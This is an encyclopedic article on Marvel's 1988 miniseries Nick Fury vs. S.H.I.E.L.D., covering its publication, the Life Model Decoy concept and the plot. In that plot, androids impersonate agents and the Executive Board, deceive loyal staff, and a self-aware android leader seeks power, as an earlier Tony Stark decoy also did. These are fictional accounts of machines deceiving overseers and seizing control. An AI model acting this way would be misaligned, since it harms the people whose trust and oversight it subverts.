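# Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D. (1988) and its android takeover

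## The 1988 miniseries and Marvel's android doubles

*Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D.* is a six-issue Marvel Comics miniseries published in 1988. Nick Fury, director of the international spy agency S.H.I.E.L.D., discovers that a secret programme, Project Delta, is replacing his agents with androids. These are Life Model Decoys (LMDs), machines that each pass for a particular living person. Their leader, the Deltite, is also an LMD and poses as the Director General, who heads the secret Executive Board above Fury. The board accuses Fury of treason and his own agency hunts him, so he goes into hiding and joins forces with an old enemy. In the last issue, the Deltite captures Fury and starts to drain his body of the Infinity Formula, the drug that keeps him from ageing. The LMD of Clay Quartermain, one of Fury's agents, realises that it is an android, turns on the others and releases the power core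 of their station. The Deltite's servants, the Encoders, kill the Deltite. The humans escape before the station explodes with all the LMDs aboard, and S.H.I.E.L.D. shuts down.

Summaries of the series disagree about who leads the takeover. The Grand Comics Database's plot summary for *Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D. #6* identifies the leader as a "Director General/Supreme Hydra LMD". The Supreme Hydra is the head of the terrorist organisation Hydra. In Earth's Mightiest Blog's *Nick Fury vs. SHIELD #1-6 (1988)*, the leader is a rogue LMD of Fury himself, which Fury spends the story trying to expose. The collected edition's blurb, reprinted in Bedetheque's *Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D.*, puts the Deltite in command of the ruling council, which fits the database's version much better than the blog's.

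### Publication

The series came out monthly from June to November 1988. Atomic Avenue's *Nick Fury Vs. S.H.I.E.L.D.* lists the issues at $3.50 each. Every issue had 48 pages in what Marvel called its "bookshelf" format, with a heavier paper cover than an ordinary comic. Bob Harras, later Marvel's editor-in-chief, wrote the series. Paul Neary drew it, Kim DeMulder inked it, Bernie Jaye coloured it and Janice Chiang lettered it. Neary also pencilled Marvel's *Captain America* for three years, according to Overstreet Access' *In Memoriam* (2024). A different artist painted or drew each cover, beginning with Jim Steranko, who had made the S.H.I.E.L.D. strip famous in the 1960s.

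| Book | Month (1988) | Title | Cover artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | June | The Delta Equation | Jim Steranko |
| Two | July | Into the Depths | Bill Sienkiewicz |
| Three | August | Uneasy Allies | M. D. Bright |
| Four | September | The Eastern Connection | Joe Jusko |
| Five | October | The Ascension Cell | Kevin Nowlan |
| Six | November | Light of Truth | Tom Palmer |

(The title of Book Five follows VCU Libraries' *Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D.* record; some listings have "The Ascension Call".)

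By 1988, Fury and S.H.I.E.L.D. had not led a series for almost twenty years. The Slings and Arrows' review of *Nick Fury vs S.H.I.E.L.D.* describes the agency as a background presence that Marvel revived every few years without success. But Mougin (1983), in *Fury Of The Past*, a history of the character for the fan magazine *Amazing Heroes*, found only one solo Fury comic after the 1960s title folded, and listed S.H.I.E.L.D. among the few Marvel titles of that decade not yet revived by 1983. According to Earth's Mightiest Blog, Marvel had been promising a Fury miniseries for years before this one. It sold well enough to lead to an ongoing series in 1989.

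Comics Review's *Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D.* (2007) traces the idea to two habits of Marvel's comics. Government agents had become villains in most of the company's other titles, and characters never grew old. The review suggests that Harras played with both in a cross between *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* and *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. This is the reviewer's inference, not Harras's own account, but Mougin's article supports the point about government agents. Mougin writes that after Vietnam and the CIA revelations of 1975, Marvel's writers made Fury a tyrant or a hero depending on what each of them thought of government agencies. Fury attacked the Fantastic Four in disguise to test new gadgets, and he engineered a takeover of his old colleague Tony Stark's company to make it build weapons again. Mougin ended by asking Marvel's writers what had turned a heroic organisation into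 "a bunch of amoral double-dealers". Harras may never have seen the question, but his plot would explain the change, because androids have replaced many of the agents.

Marvel collected the six books in a 210-page paperback in 1989, with a new cover by Bob Larkin. Bedetheque dates it to October, while the ComicBooks listing for the paperback gives January and a price of $15.95. Semic published a French edition in April 1991. The Slings and Arrows gives the ISBN of a later Marvel collection, 978-0-7851-8500-0. This is probably the 2013 edition that ComicBooks lists with Sienkiewicz as the artist, presumably because he drew a cover. Marvel also sells the first book digitally for $1.99 and includes it in its subscription library, according to its *Nick Fury Vs. S.H.I.E.L.D. (1988) #1* page.

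### Fury, his agents and Hydra

Stan Lee and Jack Kirby introduced S.H.I.E.L.D. in *Strange Tales* #135 (August 1965), when James Bond was in cinemas and *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* was on television. The initials stood for Supreme Headquarters, International Espionage, Law-Enforcement Division. The agency operates from the Helicarrier, a flying aircraft carrier. In the first story, Tony Stark, the arms inventor who is secretly Iron Man, runs the agency's weapons section.

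Fury was already the star of a war comic, *Sgt. Fury and His Howling Commandos*, and had since become a CIA colonel. In *Strange Tales* #135, dignitaries from many nations ask him to lead S.H.I.E.L.D. He protests that he is a barroom brawler and still a sergeant at heart. Then he notices a wire on his chair, rips the chair from the floor and throws it out of a porthole before the bomb in it explodes. He shouts orders at the guards and gets the job. Mougin compares him to Captain Kirk because both go on every mission when they should send someone else.

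Two of Fury's closest colleagues come from the war comic. Dum Dum Dugan and Gabe Jones served with him in the Howling Commandos and first appear as S.H.I.E.L.D. agents two issues after the agency's debut. The others joined during the 1960s strip. Jasper Sitwell is blond, crew-cut and bespectacled, with the manner of a boy scout. Clay Quartermain grins and talks fast. Jimmy Woo, a Chinese-American FBI agent from a 1956 comic, transfers to S.H.I.E.L.D. after helping Fury with a case. Countess Valentina Allegra de Fontaine, or Val, is the daughter of French Resistance members whom the Nazis executed. She threw Fury on his back with a judo move when they first met, and they soon became a couple. The possibility that one of these characters is an android matters in good part because readers in 1988 could have known them all for two decades.

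S.H.I.E.L.D. exists to fight Hydra, a secret army of hooded agents who want to rule the world and whose oath promises that if a limb is cut off, two will take its place. In the 1960s serial that Steranko took over from Lee and Kirby, the Supreme Hydra infiltrated Fury's headquarters as Agent Bronson. He was really Baron Strucker, a Nazi whom Fury had fought in the war. A.I.M. (Advanced Idea Mechanics), a group of renegade scientists that turned out to be a branch of Hydra, nearly had Fury dismissed and replaced by its own man, Count Bornag Royale. By then S.H.I.E.L.D. also had a ruling council, and in *Strange Tales* #155 a renegade scientist set out to murder its members. So Harras inherited an agency that had a council above its director and had often let impostors in.

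### Decoys

The LMD is as old as S.H.I.E.L.D. On the first page of *Strange Tales* #135, technicians are copying Fury, who stands in his underwear in an upright tub of foam rubber with electrodes taped to his body. They warn him not to move or even breathe, because the slightest error could kill him. When he walks out to the street, he meets four finished doubles of himself, and Hydra's assassins promptly destroy all four, using weapons that include a gun inside a mailbox. An LMD's whole purpose was to look enough like its Original, the human being it copied, that assassins would attack it instead.

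For some years the writers used LMDs only in this way. Marvel Fandom, a fan-written encyclopedia, lists examples in its entry on LMDs. S.H.I.E.L.D. sends out a squad of Fury LMDs to find out who is trying to kill him, and the attacker's weapons destroy them. Dugan grieves for Fury after a fire-bombing until he learns that an LMD burned instead. In *Tales of Suspense* #96 (1967), a sniper shoots an LMD of Steve Rogers, who is Captain America. LMDs deceive friends as thoroughly as enemies, and S.H.I.E.L.D. does not always tell its friends when it uses one.

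A.I.M., whose own androids were much cruder, broke into S.H.I.E.L.D.'s base to steal an LMD, but Fury stopped the raid. China did obtain the plans, and in *Captain America* #106 (1968) it sent a false Captain America to the United States to defeat and replace the real one, who beat it easily. That comic, published three years after the LMD's first appearance, already had the basic premise of the 1988 story, in which an enemy takes S.H.I.E.L.D.'s protective device and uses it to replace the person it copies.

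The strip used other robots in similar ways. Strucker, with Fury strapped into a death machine, planned to model Hydra's android warriors on Fury's body. Fury chased a mastermind called the Yellow Claw through six issues, then tore open his armour and found a robot built by the villain Doctor Doom. Characters could occasionally tell a copy from the original. In *Captain America* #227, the hero realises that a captive Nick Fury is an LMD because it isn't sweating.

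All these machines carried out somebody else's plan. The first important exception belonged to Tony Stark.

### The Tony Stark LMD

Stark had used an LMD of himself to protect his secret identity. The Mandarin, his greatest enemy, had worked out that Stark was Iron Man, so Stark arranged for him to see Stark and Iron Man in different places. The decoy would shut down once its programming had finished, and Stark afterwards locked it in his private vault.

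In *Iron Man* #17 (September 1969), as Peron recounts in *Iron Man #17*, the masked agent Madame Masque sets off a bomb in that vault. She works for Midas, a criminal who wants Stark's fortune. The bomb is meant for Stark, but he is away, and the explosion switches the LMD back on. Rescue workers searching the rubble see it climb out and believe Stark has survived.

When the real Stark gets home, he finds the android behind his desk. According to Marvel Fandom, it tells him that it will make a better Tony Stark and a better Iron Man than he does. He runs for a hidden weapon, but the LMD has put on a spare set of his armour and blasts him, then has security throw the "impostor" out of his own factory. It has already changed the signature and fingerprints in his files. The bank will not give him money and his credit card no longer works, so he can't replace his torn suit. At Avengers Mansion,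 the headquarters of his superhero team, the butler Jarvis turns him away because the android has changed the password. Stark's damaged heart depends on a powered chest plate, and he ends the day in the rain, recharging it from a parked car's battery until the owner calls the police.

The LMD takes Stark's place by looking like him, but it keeps that place mostly by controlling the records anyone would use to check his claim to be the real Stark. Once it has altered those records, every guard and bank clerk who honestly follows them ends up helping it. It even helps Fury and Captain America subdue a Hydra base without either suspecting anything, though Fury had been using LMDs for longer than anyone.

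The android then decides that it must kill its Original. Meanwhile, Midas has captured Stark but thinks he is a lookalike, so he sends him with Madame Masque to break into Stark Industries and replace the "real" Stark, who is actually the LMD. According to a reader's summary on Comic Book Roundup's *Iron Man #18* page, Stark gets into his original armour and fights the android, which falls into a smelting vat while trying to throw him in. Stark then collapses in front of the Avengers.

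The story runs through issues #17 and #18. Marvel Fandom's footnotes place its events one issue later, but the LMD melts in #18 in the reader's summary, and Marvel's page for *Iron Man (1968) #19* describes Midas abducting Stark again after Stark has survived heart surgery.

This LMD acts without orders. Comics Review's *Iron Man Marvel Masterworks volume 6* (2018) describes an android built to protect Stark's identity that "achieves sinister sentience" and takes the identity for itself. Harras's Deltites do much the same to an entire agency and have the same advantage, since the people who obey them believe they are obeying the proper authorities.

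### The Infinity Formula

Marvel had created a problem with Fury's age. He had led men in the Second World War, and Mougin calculated in 1983 that he should be about 65, but artists kept drawing him as a man of about forty. *Marvel Spotlight* #31 (December 1976), by writer Jim Starlin and artist Howard Chaykin, explained why he looked so young.

Vaughn, in *Retro Review*, recounts that Fury walked into a minefield in France during the war and nearly died. Partisans carried him to a Doctor Sternberg, who treated him and tested on him a serum that greatly slows ageing. The serum saved him, but his body came to depend on it, and he has needed an injection every year since. The comic opens decades later with a murder in Paris. Go Back to the Past relates that a caller then tells Fury that Sternberg is dead and somebody else now holds the supply. The new owner plans to make him pay, but Fury eventually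 gets the drug back.

Mougin found this explanation weak. Dugan and Jones had fought in the same war and were doing fine without any serum, so he suggested that readers might have to treat the story as apocryphal. His objection is fair, because the formula explains only Fury's agelessness. Harras kept the formula anyway and made it what the Deltite wants from Fury.

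## How the androids take control of S.H.I.E.L.D.

When Book One opens, the Deltites already control the top of S.H.I.E.L.D., though neither Fury nor the reader knows it. Sabotage has brought down the Helicarrier. Classic Marvel Forever's *S.H.I.E.L.D*, an entry on a fan site for a Marvel role-playing game, blames a swarm of mutated cockroaches. The crash cost several billion dollars and scattered the ship's operations among regional headquarters, so Fury now works from a base under a Manhattan warehouse. He leads a team to the wreck to recover its unstable power core. Hydra agents attack from a huge A.I.M. ship, steal the core and leave Clay Quartermain in critical condition. The next day, Fury hears that Quartermain has died.

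### The files at Roxxon

Jack Rollins, one of Fury's deepest undercover agents, works at the New Jersey research complex of Roxxon, an oil company that is often a villain in Marvel's comics. He calls Fury to the complex to warn him about Project Delta. Fury knows the name because S.H.I.E.L.D. once considered a retraining programme called Delta but never started it.

According to the Marvel Database on Fandom, Rollins takes Fury to the company's mainframe. Delta turns out to be a collection of highly classified files on S.H.I.E.L.D.'s agents and technology. From the shadows, the two men then see hooded figures, later named the Encoders, carrying the stolen power core.

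The files would have helped the Deltites decide whom to replace, but they would not have been enough to make a convincing copy. The Deltites took each agent's personality from the agent, in a process called encoding. S.H.I.E.L.D. had once considered sending LMDs on dangerous missions in place of its field agents, but it dropped the idea because each LMD cost too much to build and train. Classic Marvel Forever speculates that the Deltite was behind that decision, since further research might have led humans to discover it. That would fit the rest of the plan.

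Keeping the files at Roxxon presumably hid them from S.H.I.E.L.D.'s staff, but it was the Deltites' first serious mistake because it put the files within Rollins's reach.

By then the androids had replaced at least three of Fury's people: Jimmy Woo, Gail Runciter and Sidney "Gaffer" Levine, the head technician for S.H.I.E.L.D.'s more exotic field equipment. Marvel Database's cast list for Book One puts the names of copies in quotation marks, and the three humans appear in the issue only in pictures or recordings. On Marvel's website, *Didja Know... The Wondrous Ways of Jimmy Woo* also lists Woo among the Deltite's duplicates and says later comics revealed that the real Woo had survived.

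### Orders from the Executive Board

Fury reports what he has seen to the Executive Board and demands immediate authority to raid Roxxon. The Board stalls while secretly plotting to stop him.

Fury has no way of finding out why. Classic Marvel Forever describes the Board as twelve anonymous leaders from business and the military who set S.H.I.E.L.D.'s policy and spoke to Fury regularly over a video link. He answered to them, though he could overrule any other official he knew of in the agency. Because even he did not know who they were, he could not check on them.

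The Deltites did not have to replace everyone, because once they held the Board, S.H.I.E.L.D.'s agents would carry out its orders in good faith. The agency had between 3,000 and 5,000 field agents worldwide, three quarters of them undercover. Hardly anyone could have told the real Board members from impostors. Classic Marvel Forever blames the agency's "megalithic military structure" for letting the androids go unnoticed. The Board may have been steering Fury for some time. In Book One, a councilman remarks that Fury has always been a free spirit, or "so he's led to believe".

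Summaries differ on who had captured the Board. In the Grand Comics Database's plot summary for *Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D. #2*, Roxxon has infiltrated it. In the database's summary for *#6* and the collected edition's blurb, which Margins' *S.H.I.E.L.D* page also carries, the Deltite is in charge. The Roxxon version probably reflects what Fury suspects in Book Two, before he knows about the androids.

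### The case of Jack Rollins

Rollins is a problem for the Board because he is the only other person who can confirm Fury's story. The Board would have learned from Fury's report that this witness existed and where to find him. Soon afterwards, Woo, who is already an android, catches Rollins at Roxxon so that he can be copied too.

The Board then calls Fury back. Rollins is there and denies everything he had told Fury. This Rollins is an LMD, and Marvel Database lists the human Rollins as dead by the end of the issue.

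If the Deltites had only killed Rollins, his death would have made Fury's story more believable. Replacing him with a copy that retracts the story hurts Fury much more, because his own source now appears to contradict him. The copy's task is also easy, since it only has to look and sound like Rollins for one hearing, before a Board that already knows it is a copy.

The lie cannot fool Fury, who stood beside Rollins at the mainframe and saw the files. He realises that the Board is part of the conspiracy, but he has no reason to think that this man isn't Rollins, and an honest agent watching would have even less. CLZ's *The Delta Equation*, an entry in a catalogue for comic collectors, describes Rollins changing his story after "a rather intense meeting" with Woo, as though Woo had threatened or persuaded him. Its entry for the next issue, CLZ's *Into The Depths*, similarly credits the Board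 with an ability to sway loyal agents. That is a reasonable reading of the first two books alone. Harras holds back the explanation until about the midpoint of the series, as The Slings and Arrows' reviewer notes, although readers who know S.H.I.E.L.D.'s technology may guess part of it earlier.

Fury runs. The Board accuses him of treason and orders every agent to stop him, and his flight makes the charge look more plausible. His closest friends have no idea what is happening and are reluctant to obey. When Rollins tries to shoot Fury, Dum Dum Dugan stops him, and Fury escapes. The copy stays in S.H.I.E.L.D. and keeps working for the Board.

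### Loyalty interviews and a new director

In Book Two, the Board questions Fury's friends separately to test their loyalty to him. Dugan and Gabe Jones side with Fury without hesitation. Valentina is torn between her duty to the agency and her love for Fury. Jasper Sitwell chooses to obey the Board because he thinks Fury would want him to.

To the agents, this would look like the security inquiry any agency would hold after its director had fled. The Board also learns from it which agents will obey. Shortly afterwards, the Board makes Sitwell the new director.

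The Deltites replaced Sitwell even though he was following orders. According to his Marvel Database biography, they took him away on the day of his inauguration and put an LMD in his place. (He had been replaced once before, when a villain called Plantman swapped him and his colleagues at a base in Chesapeake Bay for doubles made from plants.) Sitwell obeyed because he thought Fury would want him to, so the Board may have worried that he might stop if he learned what the orders were for. Because the Board appointed him first, the android took over a post to which the real Sitwell had been promoted.

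The new director gives his first speech from a podium, surrounded by stormtroopers, with the copies of Woo and Rollins at his side. Marvel Database describes his rhetoric as demagogic and quite unlike him. Dugan and Jones are uncomfortable, but the speech doesn't prove that he is a machine, since power can also change people.

At the end of Book Two, while Quartermain's colleagues attend his funeral, the Board also interviews a copy of him. It asks the copy about Fury's methods, evidently expecting him to know what his Original knew, and keeps him in a "morpheus state" so that he won't remember the conversation.

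### Fury in hiding

Fury, meanwhile, has nowhere else to go and is living in the tunnels below Grand Central Station, disguised as a homeless man. He keeps weapons and supplies in a secret room behind the tunnel wall.

The Deltites try to make sure that nobody will take Fury in. Over several days, Rollins's copy visits the superhero teams friendly with Fury and warns them not to help him. Marvel Database's cast list for the issue includes the Avengers, their West Coast branch and the Fantastic Four. Any of these teams could probably beat the androids in a fight, but the warning comes from an official of a recognised agency that has accused Fury of treason.

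S.H.I.E.L.D. had already been growing apart from the superheroes. According to Classic Marvel Forever, the agency had limited its cooperation with superhero teams to improve its internal security, and its plan to recruit superhuman agents had collapsed when two of the first four recruits turned out to be double agents. S.H.I.E.L.D. also never expanded its small division of mutants with limited telepathic powers. The site's writer suspects the Deltite's influence here too, since telepaths and superheroes would have been a danger to it. However, the double agents, who belonged to a different conspiracy, are enough to explain why the recruitment plan failed.

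### Agent L-16

Fury goes to look at his apartment from a distance. Agents are watching it, and one follows him into the sewers and attacks him. She says she belongs to S.H.I.E.L.D., but he doubts it because he has never seen her before.

She is an LMD called L-16, and unlike the other copies she has no Original. According to the Marvel Database, the Deltites didn't model her on an existing agent because they wanted to reduce the chance that Fury would detect her. This was sensible because Fury knew his agents, but for the same reason it failed as soon as she claimed to be one. The story depends on Fury knowing them this well, although a real director might easily fail to recognise one of S.H.I.E.L.D.'s thousands of agents, most of whom are undercover.

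L-16 is stronger than a human and almost drowns him. He can't knock her out, so he hits her with a broken pipe and finally kills her with her own knife. He then finds something surprising about the body, presumably a sign that it isn't human, and faints from his wounds and the effort.

L-16's death still helps the Deltites, because a tracking device in her body switches on when she stops working and leads S.H.I.E.L.D. agents to the area. She resumes the hunt in another body, one of several she has in reserve at different stages of human ageing. (The Board first calls her L-16 and later 1-16, which may be a lettering error. Fury starts calling her "Red" in Book Five.) After the Deltites' defeat, S.H.I.E.L.D. captures the youngest of her bodies, and this L-16 eventually becomes a legitimate agent.

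Other homeless people look after Fury while he recovers. Then Woo arrives with several agents and starts killing them so that there will be no witnesses. The dead include Mary, Ham and Charlie. The Deltites can rely on the city to pay little attention to deaths in a tunnel, but Fury escapes. He has seen Woo do something the real man would never do, and he now knows that the Board has compromised Woo.

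### Valentina and other loyal humans

Fury decides he needs help and that Valentina is the person to trust. He sends her a covert message asking her to meet him the next day at their usual spot on the East River. She comes, but she has told S.H.I.E.L.D. because she thinks the best way to clear his name is to bring him in and let him explain himself. Several agents appear and try to kill him, and she is horrified.

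Valentina isn't a traitor, and she doesn't believe Fury is one either. She believes S.H.I.E.L.D. will give an innocent man a fair hearing, as a loyal agent should expect of an honest agency. But Fury has already had his hearing, with a false Rollins as the witness. "S.H.I.E.L.D. is lies, Val, all lies," he says in this issue. She hasn't seen what he has, so his story must sound to her much like a guilty man's excuse.

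Kate Neville, another human agent, has less reason to hesitate because she isn't Fury's lover. In Classic Marvel Forever's account, Fury and a new ally, Alexander Pierce, break into a series of S.H.I.E.L.D. installations, including an armoury and communications station in Philadelphia. Neville tries to arrest them there, as her job requires. The information Fury steals from the station is false, and the Deltites have leaked it for him to find.

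The androids control what S.H.I.E.L.D.'s agents know about Fury, so a human agent who hunts him may be acting as honorably as Dugan, who lets him escape.

### The copy of Eric Koenig

In Book Three, Fury recruits Pierce and Tony Stark. Stark had once lost his company to an LMD of himself, but CLZ's *Uneasy Allies* describes him as only half convinced. The killings continue. A squad of S.H.I.E.L.D. agents tries to murder an agent named John Adams Allen, but Al Mackenzie of the CIA saves him.

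By now Fury suspects that LMDs are replacing his agents. He gets his proof from a copy of Eric Koenig, the regional director in Bonn. Koenig was a German pilot who defected to the Allies during the war and joined Fury's Howling Commandos. The Deltites probably replaced him around the time of Book Two, since the human Koenig still appears there and Marvel Database's cast list also records his copy as mentioned. Fury's side captures the copy and Stark scans it. It then burns up and melts down in front of Fury, according to the Grand Comics Database's plot for *Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D. #3*.

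The other copies reveal themselves mainly through their actions. This table's details from later books come from the same database's plot summaries for *Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D.* #4 and #6.

| Agent | Copy first appears | What exposes the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Woo | Book One | It leads the killing of the homeless witnesses in Book Two. A younger Woo with damaged memories arrives in Book Four. |
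| Jack Rollins | Book One | It denies a report that Fury knows to be true. |
| Jasper Sitwell | Book Two | Its first speech as director sounds nothing like him. |
| Clay Quartermain | Book Two | It is alive during his funeral. In Book Six, it realises that it is an android. |
| Eric Koenig | Book Three (mentioned in Book Two) | It burns and melts after its capture. |

Koenig's copy shows Fury that Koenig, at least, was replaced by an android and not bribed or brainwashed. A lie or a massacre would not have shown this, because it could have been the work of a human traitor. But the copy destroys itself, so Fury loses his best evidence since Roxxon. He would have had trouble using it anyway, because the Executive Board was the authority that should have heard his case.

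## Why the androids want Nick Fury, and how their plan fails

The androids age very quickly, and they want the Infinity Formula, the wartime serum in Fury's body, to stop the aging. Readers learn this only in Book Four. For the first three issues, the Executive Board appears to be hunting Fury because of what he saw at Roxxon.

### Ageing and the formula

A new copy of Jimmy Woo arrives in *Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D. #4*, according to the Grand Comics Database's plot summary. It is younger than the copy that has served the Board since Book One, and its memories are damaged.

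The Deltites could already replace a worn-out body by moving its memories into a new one. But according to Classic Marvel Forever, each new body was a less perfect replica of a human being than the last. A Deltite could continue this way for some time, but it would gradually lose the mind it was trying to preserve. It would also become a worse spy, since a Deltite posing as Woo with gaps in its memory would have trouble deceiving people who had known him for years. They would probably also notice that he had become younger overnight.

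The problem would have grown as the plan expanded. Once the Deltites replaced the key people in S.H.I.E.L.D., they meant to make doubles of the world's corporate, political and military leaders. These doubles would have aged too fast in public, and each new body would have made them less convincing.

If the bodies stopped ageing, nobody would need to move the memories. Fury's history suggests that the formula was powerful enough to do this. According to *Clandestine Operations*, Marvel's online biography of Fury, the formula's long-term effects aged him 60 years within minutes in 1946, and a modified dose made him young again.

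Why the Deltites needed Fury himself is less obvious. He took the formula as a yearly injection, so androids who ran his agency could presumably have stolen a dose. According to Classic Marvel Forever, the formula was hidden in Fury's genetic code, and the Deltites intended to combine it with the process that created their bodies. If so, they could use him dead or alive. Comic Vine's *Madame Hydra Six* supports that reading, since the Hydra agent it describes has orders to kill Fury and recover his body. That reading would also explain why S.H.I.E.L.D. agents try to kill him in Book Two even though he is the only known source of the cure.

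### Who the Deltite is

Madame Hydra takes her orders from the Supreme Hydra, and she doesn't know that the Supreme Hydra is the Deltite. According to Comic Vine, this one android controls S.H.I.E.L.D., Hydra and Roxxon. The Grand Comics Database's summary for *Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D. #6* also describes a single android holding two offices, the "Director General/Supreme Hydra LMD".

This explains much of the first half of the story. The power core that Hydra stole could turn up at Roxxon, and the Board would not let Fury raid it, because Hydra, Roxxon and the Board were all working for the Deltite. Marvel's *S.H.I.E.L.D. Tries to Dismantle Hydra!* describes a ploy that set S.H.I.E.L.D. and Hydra against each other and spread so much mistrust that it nearly destroyed both.

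Earth's Mightiest Blog is therefore wrong to call the leader an LMD of Fury, though the mistake has some basis. According to Classic Marvel Forever, which calls the Deltite "the Creator", the android's brain and personality drew on several people, including Baron Strucker and Fury. The site describes Fury as still assembling the S.H.I.E.L.D. that followed the one in this story, so its text probably dates from around 1990 and reflects the original story. In *Secret Empire Agent*, a collection of fan-made character sheets for a role-playing game, the Deltite similarly steals the personality files of Fury, Strucker and Tony Stark. But the sheets mix in later changes to the story, so they are weaker evidence for what Harras wrote in 1988.

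The Deltite has something of Fury in its mind, but it doesn't pose as him. If it did, it could have taken over his job, as Stark's LMD took over Stark's, and the Board would not have needed to outlaw Fury and replace him with Jasper Sitwell.

### The trail to Hong Kong

In Book Four, Fury goes to Hong Kong to look for the stolen power core. Alexander Pierce, John Adams Allen and Al Mackenzie of the CIA go with him. Pierce has been carrying messages between Fury and Stark. The Deltites have laid the trail for them to follow.

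The trail leads to the core, but it is also a trap. CLZ's *The Eastern Connection* describes a Hydra base with a "gargantuan missile", where Fury's group faces "betrayal from within". Hydra ambushes them, and Allen dies. They find the core loaded into the rocket, but Hydra launches it and kills thousands of people. CLZ's *The Light Of Truth* still lists Allen in the cast of Book Six, so the Deltites may have copied him too.

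The core next matters in Book Six, aboard the Deltites' station. The rocket probably carried it there, in which case the launch killed the thousands, who were not the rocket's target. The core had kept an aircraft carrier in the air, so it could presumably run a space station and whatever machinery the Deltites needed for Fury. Their need for the core might also explain why they hadn't seized him earlier, when he still reported to the Board and they could have sent for him at any time.

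These deaths are on a far larger scale than the murders of the homeless witnesses in Book Two. A rocket launch that kills thousands can't be hidden, but the rocket belonged to Hydra, so the public would have had little reason to suspect S.H.I.E.L.D.'s leaders.

### Madame Hydra and the ascension

Madame Hydra is the sixth woman to hold that title. CLZ's cast lists confuse her with Viper, who was the first. She is an expert with a sword and follows a fierce warrior philosophy. She fails to kill Fury, though she nearly kills Pierce in one confrontation. After the ambush, the two men take her into the Himalayas as their prisoner.

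There, according to CLZ's *The Ascension Call*, she leads Fury into a trap. The Deltites capture all three and take them to their ship. She may well have meant to betray Fury, but she did not know who would be waiting. Like the S.H.I.E.L.D. agents who hunted him, she had obeyed a superior she had no reason to doubt. The Deltites lock her up with the other humans, and she changes sides.

By now, Fury has worked out what the androids want from him. His friends in New York have become suspicious too. The agency transfers Valentina to its Delta division, which is remarkably large and had been secret until then. She, Dum Dum Dugan and Gabe Jones begin their own investigation. By Book Six, Valentina is also a prisoner.

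Kate Neville, the agent who had tried to arrest Fury in Philadelphia, is there because she refused to become a Deltite. The procedure, which Classic Marvel Forever calls the Sacrament of Ending, was part of a religion the Deltite had invented to control its followers, who were promised a new Earth where structure and order would be divine. The Deltites wanted Neville to submit willingly, although they had simply seized Jack Rollins when they needed a copy of him. They planned to kill her whether or not she agreed, and to make a duplicate from her genetic code.

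The "ascension" seems to be part of the same religion. In *Secret Empire Agent*, the Deltite promises its followers a cure for their short lives. When the plan is nearly complete, the Deltite sends out an "Ascension Call", and the other androids activate and begin to close the trap around Fury. On this account, the call is both a religious promise and an order to begin the operation.

The Grand Comics Database sets the climax on a station, while Classic Marvel Forever sets it on a huge spaceship. The station could be S.H.I.E.L.D.'s own satellite, which Fandom's *Nick Fury vs. S.H.I.E.L.D. Vol 1 1* lists among the locations of Book One. Budget cuts had left only a skeleton crew aboard the satellite, which would have made it easy to take over. But Classic Marvel Forever also describes the satellite as small, which doesn't fit its account of a huge spaceship.

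### The copy of Clay Quartermain

If the Deltite was already giving Hydra orders when Hydra's agents fatally wounded the real Quartermain, it caused his death shortly before copying him.

In Book Two, the Board questions Quartermain's android copy about Fury and makes sure that the copy won't remember. The copy has Quartermain's knowledge of Fury and does not know that it is an android.

The copies of Woo and Sitwell took over the lives of men whom everyone believed to be alive. Quartermain's copy could not do the same, because S.H.I.E.L.D. had just buried him. At this stage, the Board probably valued the copy mainly for what it could tell them about Fury. The Board also had a good reason to hide the purpose of the questions, because Quartermain had been Fury's friend, and a copy accurate enough to predict what Fury would do might also care what happened to him.

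In Book Six, the copy discovers what it is and is horrified. According to Classic Marvel Forever, the copy had come back with "too much humanity" to live as an automaton or to let the Deltites finish their plan. It turns on the other LMDs and releases the power core, which the Deltites had killed thousands of people while getting off the ground. This starts a chain reaction in the station that destroys the Deltites.

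Quartermain's copy rebelled when the others had not, more likely because it had gone on thinking of itself as a human being and a loyal agent than because its memory was undamaged. When it learned the truth, it judged the Deltites as Quartermain would have. As the newest Deltite, it had not been through the repeated transfers that damaged Woo's memory, but the first Woo copy also had an intact memory, as far as anyone could tell, and still led the killing in the tunnels.

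### The Deltite's death and the end of S.H.I.E.L.D.

Meanwhile, the Deltite has Fury in its machine and starts to transfer the formula from him into itself. The copy of Gaffer Levine, S.H.I.E.L.D.'s gadget-maker, assists. Fury fights back, but the transfer has left him too weak to do much.

The other prisoners are in a gas chamber. Valentina, Neville, Pierce, Mackenzie and Madame Hydra fight their way out; according to CLZ, Madame Hydra leads them. They reach the audience chamber and find the Deltite standing over Fury. The surviving Deltites arrive soon afterwards, learn that their leader is a false prophet who never intended to take them to a better world, and kill it.

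In the Grand Comics Database's version, the killers are the Encoders, the Deltite's servants. Classic Marvel Forever says only that the killers were the surviving Deltites. The two accounts may well describe the same event, since *Secret Empire Agent* uses "Encoders" for all the android copies. The game sheets also credit Fury with exposing the Deltite and leading the revolt, which is hard to reconcile with Classic Marvel Forever's account of a man barely able to resist.

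The humans escape in life pods. The Deltites stay behind because they would rather die than live in a world run by chaotic, emotional humans, and the station explodes with them aboard. Quartermain's copy made sure the androids could not carry on without the Deltite. If the Encoders had killed their leader and done nothing else, the remaining androids would still have had Fury, the machine and control of S.H.I.E.L.D.

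S.H.I.E.L.D. does not survive either. Classic Marvel Forever says the United Nations Security Council disbands it, while Marvel's history of Hydra says a weary Fury does. Both could be true if the Council gives the order and Fury carries it out. Marvel's biography of Fury describes him travelling the world to close the agency's bases and destroy its most dangerous technology. Nearly all of its remaining agents appear to be dead.

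Exhausted, Fury then retires to Nova Scotia with Neville. Pierce becomes caretaker of the skyscraper that had been S.H.I.E.L.D.'s headquarters. Madame Hydra ends up in a psychiatric hospital, where, according to Fandom's *Madame Hydra Six (Earth 616)*, she becomes obsessed with Pierce.

### How independent the androids are

In the 1988 story, the Deltite acts on its own behalf. Classic Marvel Forever calls it a rogue LMD that had used new technology to make its fellow androids almost perfect replicas of life. *Secret Empire Agent* says it began as a basic labourer at S.H.I.E.L.D., became self-aware and wanted power over the people it believed had made it. Marvel did not give it different makers until 1994.

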